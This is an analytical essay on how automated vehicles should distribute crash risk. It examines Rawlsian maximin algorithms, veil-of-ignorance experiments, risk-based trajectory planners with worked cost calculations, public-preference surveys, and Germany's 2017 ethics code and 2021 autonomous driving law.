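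Ranking road users by a feature that seems relevant can still have bad side effects. If a vehicle hits a motorcyclist who is wearing a helmet rather than one who isn't, because the first is more likely to survive, it gives riders a reason not to wear helmets. If it hits the rider without a helmet, it seems to punish a minor offence with death. Giving a low rank to people who cross on red has the same drawback. Evans and colleagues ask what should happen if the survey data threaten civil or human rights, but their theory has no step that would reject such data. Regulators would need to screen the ranking before a vehicle used it.

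### The Rawlsian algorithm

Derek Leben, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, proposed a different procedure in *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017). It follows Rawls's argument that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose by maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst-off person fares best. The vehicle estimates the probability of survival for everyone involved under each manoeuvre. It then finds the lowest probability for each manoeuvre and chooses the manoeuvre with the highest minimum.

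| Manoeuvre | Each pedestrian | Bystander | Passenger | Lowest chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mount the pavement | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Hit the barrier | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The vehicle stays in its lane. If the passenger had a 0.5 chance of surviving the barrier, the lane and the barrier would tie. The 2017 version would then discard every 0.5, leaving only values of 1 (certain survival) for both manoeuvres, so the vehicle would choose at random. *Ethics for Robots* (Leben, 2019) replaces this rule with leximin, which discards only one of the tied values for each manoeuvre. The next-lowest value is 0.5 for the lane, because of the second pedestrian, and 1 for the barrier, so the vehicle would hit the barrier. Under leximin, the number of people at risk therefore matters only when the worst-off fare equally badly under each manoeuvre.

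Leben thinks that moral intuitions evolved to help self-interested individuals cooperate, and that engineers should solve the problem of cooperation directly instead of matching public opinion and copying its biases. His algorithm ignores occupation, race, religion and sexual orientation, and considers age only because it affects survival. A frail 80-year-old is less likely than a young adult to survive a given impact, so the algorithm tends to protect the older person, whereas Moral Machine users strongly favoured the young.

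### When a small gain outweighs many deaths

The 2017 article illustrates Leben's proposal with a vehicle that can hit four pedestrians, leaving each with a 0.05 chance of survival, or swerve into a wall, leaving its passenger with a 0.01 chance. Under maximin, the vehicle hits the pedestrians, which means about 3.8 expected deaths instead of about 1. If the two probabilities were swapped, the vehicle would hit the wall.

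The difference can be far larger. Suppose a vehicle can hit a cyclist, who would have a 0.50 chance of survival, or force a coach off the road, where each of its 40 passengers would have a 0.51 chance. Under maximin, the vehicle forces the coach off the road. This raises the lowest chance of survival by one percentage point but raises expected deaths from 0.5 to 19.6.

Keeling rejected Leben's algorithm in 2018. His case relies partly on continuity, an axiom of rational choice. It implies that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of C is small enough. The economist John Harsanyi had already shown in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) that maximin conflicts with continuity. His example is a choice between a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago that requires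 a flight. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin recommends the New York job however safe the flight is.

In the coach example, someone behind the veil has a 1-in-41 chance of being the cyclist. Their chance of dying is 1.2% if the vehicle hits the cyclist and 47.8% if it hits the coach. Rawls could respond that people behind the veil have no basis for calculating such odds. But Leben's algorithm already uses probabilities of survival, and it is hard to see why it should use those and ignore the odds of being each person. Keeling also questions whether Rawls's principle applies to probabilities of survival. Rawls was concerned with distributing primary goods, which people want whatever else they want, and a chance of survival is not obviously a primary good, even though survival is.

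Leben rejects calculations based on the odds because they let benefits to many people outweigh one person's suffering, and he thinks each individual's agreement matters more. This defence seems weak here because each of the 40 people on the coach also has to agree. He also argues that any moral rule will have counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. This is probably true, but some results are much worse than others, and a rule that sacrifices 19 lives for one percentage point needs a better defence.

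Maximin can go wrong even with only two people. Suppose one manoeuvre leaves an injured man with a 0.10 chance of survival and a healthy woman unharmed. Another raises his chance to 0.12 and lowers hers to 0.15. Maximin chooses the second. In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka (2025) defends Rawls's principle for distributing goods in society, but does so by comparing how well off particular people are with how well off they could have been. By that standard, the woman seems to have a much stronger complaint, since she loses 85 percentage points so that the man can gain 2.

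Designers could avoid these results by treating chances of survival within, say, 0.05 of each other as equal. A vehicle's estimates are unlikely to be more precise than that. With this tolerance, leximin would choose the wall, the cyclist, and the manoeuvre that leaves the woman unharmed. But a gap of 0.06 would still outweigh any number of deaths, so in the running case the vehicle would stay in its lane even if thirty people were on the crossing. The tolerance can also make comparisons inconsistent, because 0.40 counts as equal to 0.44, and 0.44 to 0.48, but 0.40 does not count as equal to 0.48.

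Another objection is that the algorithm gives the most protection to the person most likely to die, which could discourage people from taking precautions. Leben convincingly replies that crash dilemmas are rare and that a helmet or a strong car body helps in every other crash.

The scale at which the rule applies is a more serious problem. *Towards Just AI Systems*, a forum post on Rawlsian algorithms, argues that each system can satisfy Rawls's principle without society as a whole satisfying it. The example with the four pedestrians and the wall shows why. If everyone is equally likely to be any of the five people, always hitting the pedestrians makes each person nearly four times as likely to die in such a crash as always swerving does. Regulators who used maximin to choose a policy would therefore have vehicles swerve, whereas a vehicle that applied maximin in each crash would hit the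 pedestrians.

### What people choose behind the veil

Leben suggests that maximin may seem less strange to people who really do not know which person they will be. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested how such ignorance affects choices in seven experiments with 6,261 participants. Some participants first imagined that they could be any of the people in a dilemma and said what they would want. When they then answered the ordinary version, they gave more utilitarian answers than participants who had not done this exercise.

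*Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) describes the vehicle case, in which nine pedestrians are in the path of a vehicle with one passenger. Some participants imagined having a 1-in-10 chance of being the passenger and a 9-in-10 chance of being a pedestrian. Assuming that swerving kills the passenger and staying on course kills the pedestrians, their chance of survival is 90% if the vehicle swerves and 10% if it doesn't. Participants who had imagined this were more likely to say that the law should require vehicles to save the greater number. This contrasts with the 2015 surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, whose participants disliked such laws.

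The shift also appeared in the footbridge dilemma, a medical dilemma and a decision about real money. In the money decision, according to The Ladders, participants chose between a charity that would use $200 to cure two people of blindness in India and one that would cure one person in the United States. The researchers picked one participant at random and carried out that person's decision.

An early summary of this research, *Veil of Ignorance Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (2017), describes the results as "contrary to the Rawlsian account", but they do not count against leximin. In the vehicle case, someone dies whatever the vehicle does, so the lowest chance of survival is zero under both options. Leximin discards one zero from each. Staying on course still leaves eight people with no chance, and swerving leaves none, so leximin also favors swerving. Only Leben's 2017 version gives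 a different result, because it discards all the zeros and then chooses at random. To find out whether people prefer maximin to saving the most lives, researchers need a dilemma in which the two conflict.

### Better judgment or a different question?

Bruno and colleagues report the criticism that, in the vehicle case, even a selfish participant would want the vehicle to swerve, because they have a 9-in-10 chance of being a pedestrian. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2021) therefore gave participants an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian. Participants still tended to favour saving more people, and their willingness to buy such a vehicle matched their moral judgments more closely.

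Even odds are not fairer, though. If there are nine pedestrians, each has a 1-in-18 chance of being the participant, while the passenger has a 1-in-2 chance. The original odds give all ten people the same chance. Even odds are useful because they remove the selfish reason for swerving, so participants who still want the vehicle to swerve must have another reason.

Participants in the original experiments gave their final answers to the same ordinary question as everyone else, so a difference in the question alone can't explain the shift. Huang and colleagues ruled out three other explanations: anchoring on an earlier answer, practice in thinking about probabilities, and taking other people's perspectives in general. The exercise seems to have persuaded some participants that an impartial choice was the right one.

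Whether their judgment improved depends on what had influenced it before. Self-interest may bias a passenger who opposes swerving, and the veil is a good remedy for that. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias* (2021), Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked 414 participants in one study and 1,276 in another who should get a ventilator during a COVID-19 shortage. Older participants normally opposed giving priority to the young, but supported it once they had imagined not knowing whether they were younger or older.

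In the footbridge case, by contrast, people who refuse to push the man are not protecting themselves. They may think it is wrong to use a man's body to stop a trolley, and asking them to calculate their own chance of survival ignores that objection. Greene and colleagues interpret the shift in people's judgments as further support for consequentialism, but the experiment's design produces part of that support, because choosing the best odds of survival behind the veil amounts to minimising expected deaths.

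The veil also does not always lead to utilitarian choices. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Those who did not know their own position prioritized the worst-off more often than those who did. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* reports that this happened in all five studies, that participants often gave fairness as their reason, and that those behind the veil were more likely than the control group to endorse their choice later. This later endorsement is some evidence of better judgment, since people are less likely to stand by an answer that came only from the wording of the question.

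The two lines of research are compatible, because the assistant could help the worst-off, whereas in the vehicle case somebody died either way. Impartial people might therefore care about both the worst-off and the total. Bruno and colleagues came closer to separating these two concerns by offering a maximin option alongside a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian one. Their first study, which had 239 Italian participants, compared a thick veil, which hides all information about who is involved, with a thin one, which gives the odds of being each person. The veil affected participants' judgments, but the effect seemed to depend on the order in which they learned the details, so a single survey of this kind is weak evidence of what people would accept on reflection. A survey for regulators could present the information in several orders. It could use the lane and the barrier from the running case,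 where maximin favours the lane and minimising expected deaths favours the barrier.

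## Distributing risk instead of choosing victims

Most surveys about crashes, including those that use a veil of ignorance, ask who should die when a death is unavoidable. Real vehicles are rarely in that situation, but they constantly change other people's chances of injury, for instance by braking late or passing a cyclist closely. Some philosophers and engineers therefore want designers to decide how a vehicle should distribute risk, and to treat crash dilemmas as rare extreme cases.

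### The dispute over trolley cases

*The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) describes three differences between programming a vehicle and standing at a trolley switch. First, the outcomes of the vehicle's actions are uncertain. Second, many people decide the vehicle's response in advance, whereas the person at the switch decides alone and on the spot. Third, trolley cases leave out who is responsible for the danger, which matters a great deal after a real crash.

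The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich raised another doubt in 2018. A crash dilemma requires a crash that the vehicle cannot avoid and enough control to choose between victims. Krügel (2024) explains in the dissertation *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that these conditions rarely occur together, because a vehicle that can still swerve precisely can usually avoid the crash. Himmelreich also considers the question political. A society has to agree on how its vehicles behave, and it is unlikely to agree about trolley cases.

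Davnall (2020), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, goes further, arguing that the best response in every such case is an emergency stop in a straight line, because a car brakes less well when it swerves. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, reply that this may not hold if one obstacle is closer than the other. Neither objection applies to the running case, where the brakes have failed and the steering still works, but few crashes meet these conditions.

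*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) rejects four arguments against using trolley cases: that they will not happen, that they differ morally from real collisions, that vehicles cannot deliberate in the way they require, and that they pose the wrong question. The first argument is weak because a case can help isolate one moral consideration even if nobody ever meets it on the road. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* points out that critics have to name a difference that prevents conclusions about trolleys from applying to vehicles.

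Uncertainty affects some conclusions drawn from trolley cases. Krügel and Uhl (2024) note in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that a utilitarian clearly prefers one certain death to two. It is less clear that a utilitarian must prefer a one-half chance of one death to a one-third chance of two. The first option has fewer expected deaths (0.5 against 0.67), but minimising expected deaths is only one of several utilitarian ways to evaluate risk. Trolley cases can therefore help identify which factors matter, such as the number of people harmed or who is responsible, but designers need a further principle for combining these factors with probability.

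### A car between a cyclist and a lorry

Geisslinger and colleagues use the example of an automated vehicle driving between a cyclist and a lorry. Moving away from the cyclist brings it closer to the lorry, and a collision with the lorry would mainly hurt the vehicle's own passenger. The table gives invented figures for a million such journeys. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harm is 0.9 for a cyclist hit by the vehicle and 0.3 for the passenger in a collision with the lorry. Nobody else is hurt.

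| Position | Collisions with cyclist | Collisions with lorry | Harm to cyclists | Harm to passengers | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Nearer the lorry | 1 | 4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

An engineer who only wants to avoid collisions would keep the vehicle midway, which means four collisions instead of five. Moving nearer the lorry reduces total harm but doubles the passenger's share. Over a million journeys, the vehicle's position in the lane determines who gets hurt, even though no single journey involves choosing a victim. Following distance and braking have similar effects. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 review, cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's view that such technical decisions are also moral choices.

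A 2014 Google patent describes how a vehicle could adjust its lane position to move away from a truck on one side, even if this brings it closer to a small car on the other. It also considers leaving more room for vulnerable road users. The European Union dealt with a simpler case of shifting risk when it decided to prohibit bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some cars, after studies found that they made collisions more dangerous for pedestrians and cyclists. Regulators can detect a bull bar much more easily than a car's tendency to drive 20 centimetres closer to cyclists.

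### How a planner estimates risk

A planner is the software that decides where a vehicle goes next. In their 2021 article, Geisslinger and colleagues outlined a planner that distributes risk by explicit principles. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp built it in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). At every time step, the planner generates many paths, calculates each road user's risk on each path, sets aside the paths that are too dangerous, and picks the remaining one with the lowest penalty score.

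Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. A neural network predicts each road user's probable path and how far they might deviate from it. The planner then calculates how likely each of them is to end up where the vehicle plans to be. Sensor errors and people hidden behind parked cars also make collisions more likely, but the 2022 version leaves these out.

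The harm estimate starts from how abruptly a collision would change each party's speed:

Δv for A = (mass of B / combined mass) × relative speed

Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 10 metres per second. The cyclist's speed changes by 1,500/1,600 × 10 = 9.4 metres per second and the car's by only 0.6. If the same car hits a 13,500 kg lorry, the car's speed changes by 9 and the lorry's by 1. A second formula turns the change in speed, together with the area of impact, into a probability of serious injury or worse:

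H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants from American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age and gender, so a frail pedestrian gets no more protection than an athlete, unlike in Leben's algorithm.

Each moment along a path carries its own risk of hitting a given person. These risks are not independent, so the planner uses the highest one instead of adding them up.

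### The cap and the cost function

Before comparing paths, the planner rules out those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed this maximum and staying behind would not, the vehicle stays behind, however much time it loses. If every path exceeds the maximum, the planner ignores speed and comfort and considers only how the paths distribute risk.

It scores that distribution with four terms, where *n* is the number of road users, *R* is a person's risk and *H* is the harm to that person.

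| Term | Formula | What raises the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | J_B = sum of all R / *n* | A high average risk |
| Equality | J_E = sum of the differences in R between all pairs / number of pairs | Unequal risks |
| Worst-off | J_M = (largest H)^γ, with γ at least 1 | A severe possible injury, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | J_R = sum of *r* × R, with *r* from 0 to just under 1 | Nothing: this term is subtracted |

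The total is

J = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

and on ordinary paths the planner adds costs for lost time and discomfort.

The 2021 article explains why no single term is enough. Minimising total risk alone can leave one person with nearly all of it. Under the equality term alone, two certain deaths score better than a 1% chance that one of the two people suffers a harm of 0.01, because the deaths expose both people to the same risk. Under the worst-off term alone, inflicting a harm of 0.99 on any number of people scores better than accepting a 1% chance of one death. With equal weights and γ = 1, the combined function avoids both results because the difference in total risk is close to 1 in each case and outweighs the other terms.

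In the classic trolley problem, the two options score the same on equality and on the worst-off term, so the choice depends on total risk, and the vehicle kills one person instead of five. If each of the five would suffer a harm of only 0.2, total risk is also the same, and the vehicle hits the five because that option scores better on the other two terms.

The responsibility term appears to contain a mistake. Geisslinger and colleagues give it the same weight as total risk so that the planner never gains by needlessly endangering a responsible person. But their printed formula divides total risk by *n* and not the responsibility term. With four people and *r* = 0.5, a careless pedestrian's risk would have a weight of 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so these two terms would reward the vehicle for endangering them. The calculations below fix this by dividing the responsibility term by *n* as well.

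### The running case

The running example involves two pedestrians, a bystander and a passenger. If death counts as a harm of 1, each person's risk is their chance of death. Staying in the lane gives each pedestrian a risk of 0.5 and the other two a risk of 0, so the average is 0.25. Four of the six pairs of people differ in risk by 0.5, so the equality term is 2.0 / 6 = 0.33.

The worst-off term depends on how the 0.5 chance of death arises, which the original table does not specify. If the vehicle will certainly hit the pedestrians and half of such impacts are fatal, H is 0.5, because harm in the planner is itself a probability of injury. If the vehicle has a 0.5 chance of hitting them and would certainly kill them if it did, H is 1.

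| Manoeuvre | Total risk | Equality | Worst-off, impact certain | Worst-off, death certain on impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mount the pavement | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Hit the barrier | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 1 |

If the impact is certain, equal weights and γ = 1 give costs of 1.08 for the lane, 1.40 for the pavement and 1.05 for the barrier. The vehicle therefore chooses the barrier, by a margin of only 0.03. It would stay in its lane if the worst-off term had more than 1.33 times the weight of the others. If death is certain on impact, the worst-off term is the same for every manoeuvre, and the vehicle chooses the barrier whatever positive weights the other two terms have.

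The responsibility term gives the red light a graded effect. If each pedestrian has a responsibility of 0.5 and the impact is certain, the cost of the lane falls by 0.125, to 0.96, and the vehicle stays in the lane. It still does so with three pedestrians, but with four or more it hits the barrier. Under Ethical Valence Theory, by contrast, a greater number of pedestrians could not make up for a low rank.

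However, people in no danger can also change the result. Suppose the responsibility term is left out and six more people are waiting safely at the kerb. The total risk and equality terms are averages, so both shrink, but the worst-off term stays the same. The lane now has the lower score, at 0.778 against 0.780 for the barrier, so the vehicle drives at the pedestrians. Geisslinger and colleagues average the terms so that their range does not depend on how many road users are present. As a side effect, the decision can depend on how many uninvolved people the sensors detect, which seems impossible to justify to the pedestrians. Designers could avoid this by counting only people who are endangered by at least one available path.

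### Simulations and later planners

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others constructed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the vehicle's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They weighted all the ethical principles equally. The simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the vehicle, so the researchers left out the responsibility term.

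Most risks were close to zero, so the analysis focused on the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner's own vehicle faced about as much risk as the selfish planner's, but other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less than they did with the selfish planner. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the most risk because collisions hurt them more.

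The ethical planner's design partly guarantees this result, because the planner lowers other people's risk as calculated by the same model the researchers used to measure success. The simulated accidents are a more independent test, and in them the harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence that the planner prevents injuries to others is much weaker than the evidence that it lowers their calculated risk.

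In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) criticise the planner for calculating risk only from the vehicle's point of view. A vehicle overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have its exact path planned, but the other driver doesn't know that path. Their own planner estimates how uncertain others are about the vehicle's movements. They ran it in 683 scenarios, minimising the vehicle's own risk, other people's risk, or the average of the two.

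The average setting lowered the risk to other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic setting, and raised the vehicle's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. Considering only other people's risk produced the highest overall risk, because the vehicle endangered itself so much. These figures also come from a model, and the researchers set other people's uncertainty by hand. The other vehicles again did not react, so the simulations cannot show whether drivers would take advantage of a vehicle that accounts for their risk by pushing in front of it.

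*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a planner that learned its behaviour in simulation. It kept its distance behind a cyclist and did not overtake on a two-way road with dense oncoming traffic. This is considerate to the cyclist, but people in the vehicles behind might find it less acceptable.

In 2023, the Technical University of Munich (TUM) announced that it would test the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues on the road with its research vehicle EDGAR. The published results for all three planners come from simulations.

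### What people prefer when outcomes are uncertain

In two studies reported in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) asked 1,638 people about vehicles that could either stay in their lane, endangering a pedestrian on a crossing, or swerve, endangering a bystander on the pavement. The researchers told some participants the probability of each collision and told others that it was unknown.

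When participants knew the probabilities, their preferences changed considerably with them. But they tended to regard staying in the lane and making an emergency stop as a reasonable default, even when swerving had the lower expected harm. They also judged the default more leniently after it had gone wrong. Moral Machine users, who knew that every death was certain, had hardly any preference for staying on course. People may care more about a predictable default when nobody can be sure that swerving will help.

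Mobility Lab, a transport research site, summed up the finding as staying in lane "even if more people will die". That is misleading, because each manoeuvre endangered only one person. The experiment also tied the manoeuvre to the victim's location, so participants may have wanted to protect people on the pavement rather than avoid swerving itself. *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Lawlor, 2022) offers a reason for staying in lane by default that fits either motive. Lawlor argues that a vehicle should not swerve if that imposes risk on others, even if diverting the trolley is right, because of how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed on the road.

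People also respond to the risk of injury when choosing between themselves and others. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021), participants programmed their vehicle to save either five pedestrians or its driver. Most saved the pedestrians, but the choice depended on how much risk they thought the people involved would face.

Krügel and Uhl moved from emergencies to ordinary driving. They showed 1,807 people in Germany an automated vehicle between two other road users and asked them to position it with a 99-step slider. The overall probability of a collision was very small, but it was lowest in the middle and rose toward either side. Any collision would kill everyone involved.

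Participants did not simply minimise collisions. When the car on one side carried one person and the car on the other carried five, the fitted results placed an empty automated vehicle about 61 steps from the fuller car, beyond the midpoint of about 50. The invented collision figures from the cyclist example illustrate the trade-off. At the midpoint, two collisions per million journeys with each car would kill 2 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 12 people. Nearer the emptier car, one collision with the fuller car and four with the emptier one would kill 5 + 4 = 9, but the person travelling alone would face four times the risk of each person in the other car. Most participants were apparently willing to accept some inequality between individuals to save lives overall.

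Participants' choices did not differ significantly when they imagined themselves inside the automated vehicle, although moving off the midpoint increased their own risk. The fitted distance was still about 58 steps. In a follow-up with 108 people, 92% knew that the middle was safest for them, so misunderstanding does not explain the result.

Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma may be milder when risks are small. This is possible, but their comparison with the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues is uneven. In those surveys, people also approved of sacrificing themselves and mainly objected when they had to say which vehicle they would buy. Krügel and Uhl asked only where the vehicle should drive. The study they propose, in which participants lose money whenever "their" vehicle crashes, would be a better test.

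The sample was also less representative than its matching by age, gender and region suggests. In an earlier version of the article (Krügel and Uhl, 2022), only 1,807 of 4,104 people answered both comprehension questions correctly and could take part. In that version's analysis of empty vehicles, participants who solved a well-known arithmetic puzzle left about three steps more room for the fuller car than those who did not. Excluding people who failed the comprehension questions may therefore have exaggerated how much the public cares about the number of people at risk.

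Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, repeated the exercise with almost 11,000 people in eight countries and found very similar preferences. Participants in the German study had given cyclists slightly more room than a lone car passenger, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.088), and participants in the larger study gave cyclists no extra room. Because every collision in both studies was fatal, neither measured how much extra room people would give cyclists for being easier to injure.

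### Choices that the formula does not settle

Under equal weights, the worst-off term can outweigh the others because it ignores probability, whereas the risks in everyday traffic are tiny because collisions are unlikely. Suppose one path has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a harm of 0.9 to one of two people, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a harm of 0.8. The second path is almost 900 times riskier. With equal weights and γ = 1, the planner still chooses it unless the cap rules it out, because its worst-off term is 0.1 lower and its other terms together are only about 0.001 higher. Raising γ shrinks the worst-off term, but γ would have to be about 64 to reverse the choice in this example. A regulator therefore can't tell how equal weights will affect the planner's choices without also checking γ.

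Geisslinger and colleagues want user studies to help set the weights, and leave open whether the weights should differ between countries or even individuals. The slider experiment suggests that total risk should count for more than equality, but researchers cannot derive numerical weights from it, because total risk and its distribution changed together whenever participants moved the vehicle. They would need questions that vary one while holding the other constant.

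Krügel and Uhl argue that public judgments could also make such settings legitimate. Under a contract theory, people may impose a risk on others only if those affected have agreed to it, and a survey of a representative sample could serve as a form of collective agreement. Respondents also answer before they know which crash they will be in, so self-interest has less influence. But averaging their answers does not produce an agreement, because the person in the emptier car still has a reason to object to the extra risk, even if most respondents approved of it.

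The harm scale also contains a judgment. Geisslinger and colleagues decline to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, and use the probability of serious injury or worse. A collision that would certainly break someone's leg badly and one that would certainly kill them therefore both score close to 1. If the planner minimized only total risk, it would choose one death over two serious fractures. Most people would presumably disagree, and a regulator who wanted to follow them would have to assign a number to how much worse death is than serious injury.

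Speed limits already imply a view about how much risk is worth accepting for mobility, but Geisslinger and colleagues leave society to decide the cap on risk. Current rules offer little help in choosing a number. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), UN and EU regulations require the absence of "unreasonable" risk, while parts of the German rules seem to assume no risk at all. A cap on the risk of each manoeuvre also does not limit the total risk. If a vehicle may overtake whenever the risk of seriously injuring a cyclist is below 1 in 100,000, and a busy street sees 1,000 such manoeuvres a day, the cap allows up to one expected serious injury every 100 days.

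In a 2024 dissertation, Poszler, one of the planner's developers, lists value-laden terms that still need a technical definition before a vehicle can apply such principles. Responsibility is probably the hardest to define.

### Should responsible people bear more risk?

The philosopher Antti Kauppinen argues in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2021) that minimising harm is not always right, because someone who voluntarily helped to create the danger and had a reasonable alternative is liable to bear more of the risk. Kauppinen applies this first to people who use automated vehicles. Because they choose an activity that foreseeably endangers others, vehicles should, other things being equal, shift risk from bystanders to their users.

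Geisslinger and colleagues adopt part of this view. Their planner assigns a small responsibility to every motorised road user because of the vehicle's mass, and more to anyone who breaks a traffic rule. To detect violations, it calculates the area each person could legally reach at each moment. If a collision would happen outside that area, the person is responsible for it. Geisslinger and colleagues also hope to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of vehicles they expect to stop.

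Fairness and deterrence can require different values of *r*. A child who chases a ball into the road has done little wrong and will not be deterred, so both reasons support a low value. Deterrence might justify a high value for an adult who regularly forces vehicles to brake, but fairness would hardly justify a serious injury. A vehicle also cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one running for their life. Geisslinger and colleagues use this example themselves and accept that such errors will happen.

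In the running case, the pedestrians crossed on red, but the danger also depended on the brakes failing. If someone neglected the brakes, that person shares the responsibility but is probably not at the crossing, and the planner can shift risk only among the people who are there. If it assigns the passenger the same responsibility as the pedestrians, 0.5, for choosing to travel by car, and if the weights are equal and an impact is certain, staying in the lane scores 0.958 and steering into the barrier scores 0.975. The vehicle stays in its lane because that score is lower. With a passenger responsibility of 0.62, it would steer into the barrier.

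Neither Meder and colleagues nor Krügel and Uhl asked people how much responsibility should count. In 2019, Sütfeld and colleagues recommended studying this, noting that common sense gives people on the pavement priority over those who step into the road. Users of the Moral Machine preferred to spare people who cross legally, but they were choosing between certain deaths. They might accept a slightly higher risk for someone who crosses on red and still reject a rule that would let the vehicle kill that person.

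## Starting from duties and traffic law and adding exceptions

A cost function trades considerations against each other, so a strong enough public preference can change almost any decision. Designers who take a deontological approach begin with duties that no preference may override. They rank other rules, such as traffic laws, below these duties and state in advance when a vehicle may break a lower-ranked rule. Public opinion then matters mainly in choosing the duties and deciding which exceptions are tolerable.

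### The German code

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed 14 experts to draw up guidelines for automated driving. A former constitutional court judge, Udo Di Fabio, chaired the group, which included philosophers, engineers, an auxiliary bishop, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The group published 20 rules (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017).

One rule requires vehicles to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The commission knew this could go wrong, for instance if a vehicle avoided a pedestrian by hitting a road tanker and caused an oil spill. It kept the rule because vehicles can apply it, whereas no vehicle can yet foresee all the consequences of damaging property.

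The code prohibits a vehicle in an unavoidable accident from distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and from offsetting victims against one another. Under the code, people who help create traffic risks must also not sacrifice those who do not.

TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with commission member Christoph Lütge, is headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". The ban on using personal features conflicts with Moral Machine users' strong preference for sparing the young. The conflict is milder in Bigman and Gray's surveys, where most people chose equal treatment when given that option.

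The ban also applies only when an accident is unavoidable. A vehicle may still slow down more for children near a school than for adults, and the code calls for defensive driving that keeps the risk to vulnerable road users as low as possible. This could give children much of the extra protection people want for them without a vehicle choosing an older victim.

### Can a duty-based code count victims?

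The commission found it harder to decide whether vehicles may take into account the number of people at risk than whether they may take into account people's age. It followed a 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a law that would have allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked aircraft. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would reduce them to instruments. Yet the commission wrote in its code that programming vehicles to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

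The commission reconciles the two by noting that programmers write the rule before anyone knows who will be in the crash. If the rule lowers the risk to every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest at that point, including the people it later harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand although it will injure a few people.

This resembles a choice behind the veil of ignorance, but the condition of equal benefit is hard to meet. Suppose a rule that minimises victims lowers the yearly risk of death from 10 to 5 in a million for people who usually walk in groups, and from 10 to 9 in a million for people who cycle alone. Both groups benefit, but the cyclists benefit less because the vehicle will more often steer towards someone on their own. Read literally, the commission's condition excludes this rule. A weaker condition,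 that nobody's risk may rise, would allow it, though the cyclists could still ask for a rule that shares the benefit more evenly.

The commission refused to conclude that a vehicle may sacrifice one person to save several. Its members could not agree on cases where several people are already in danger and the only question is how many of them to save. Unfortunately, many crash dilemmas are of this kind.

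In the running case, the code rules out steering onto the pavement, since the bystander has no part in the danger. The commission says that car users have no duty to sacrifice their own lives for others, which is a reason against steering into the barrier. But the pedestrians did not make the brakes fail. If they count as uninvolved, the vehicle must not sacrifice them either, and the passenger has to bear the risk. If crossing on red makes them participants, the lane and the barrier both remain options, and the choice depends on the question about numbers that the commission left open.

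### What the 2021 law kept

The German cabinet adopted an action plan to implement the code, according to Traffic Technology Today. The Act on Autonomous Driving then entered into force on 28 July 2021. It allows driverless vehicles in defined areas if a human "Technical Supervisor" can intervene (Luther, *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving*, 2021).

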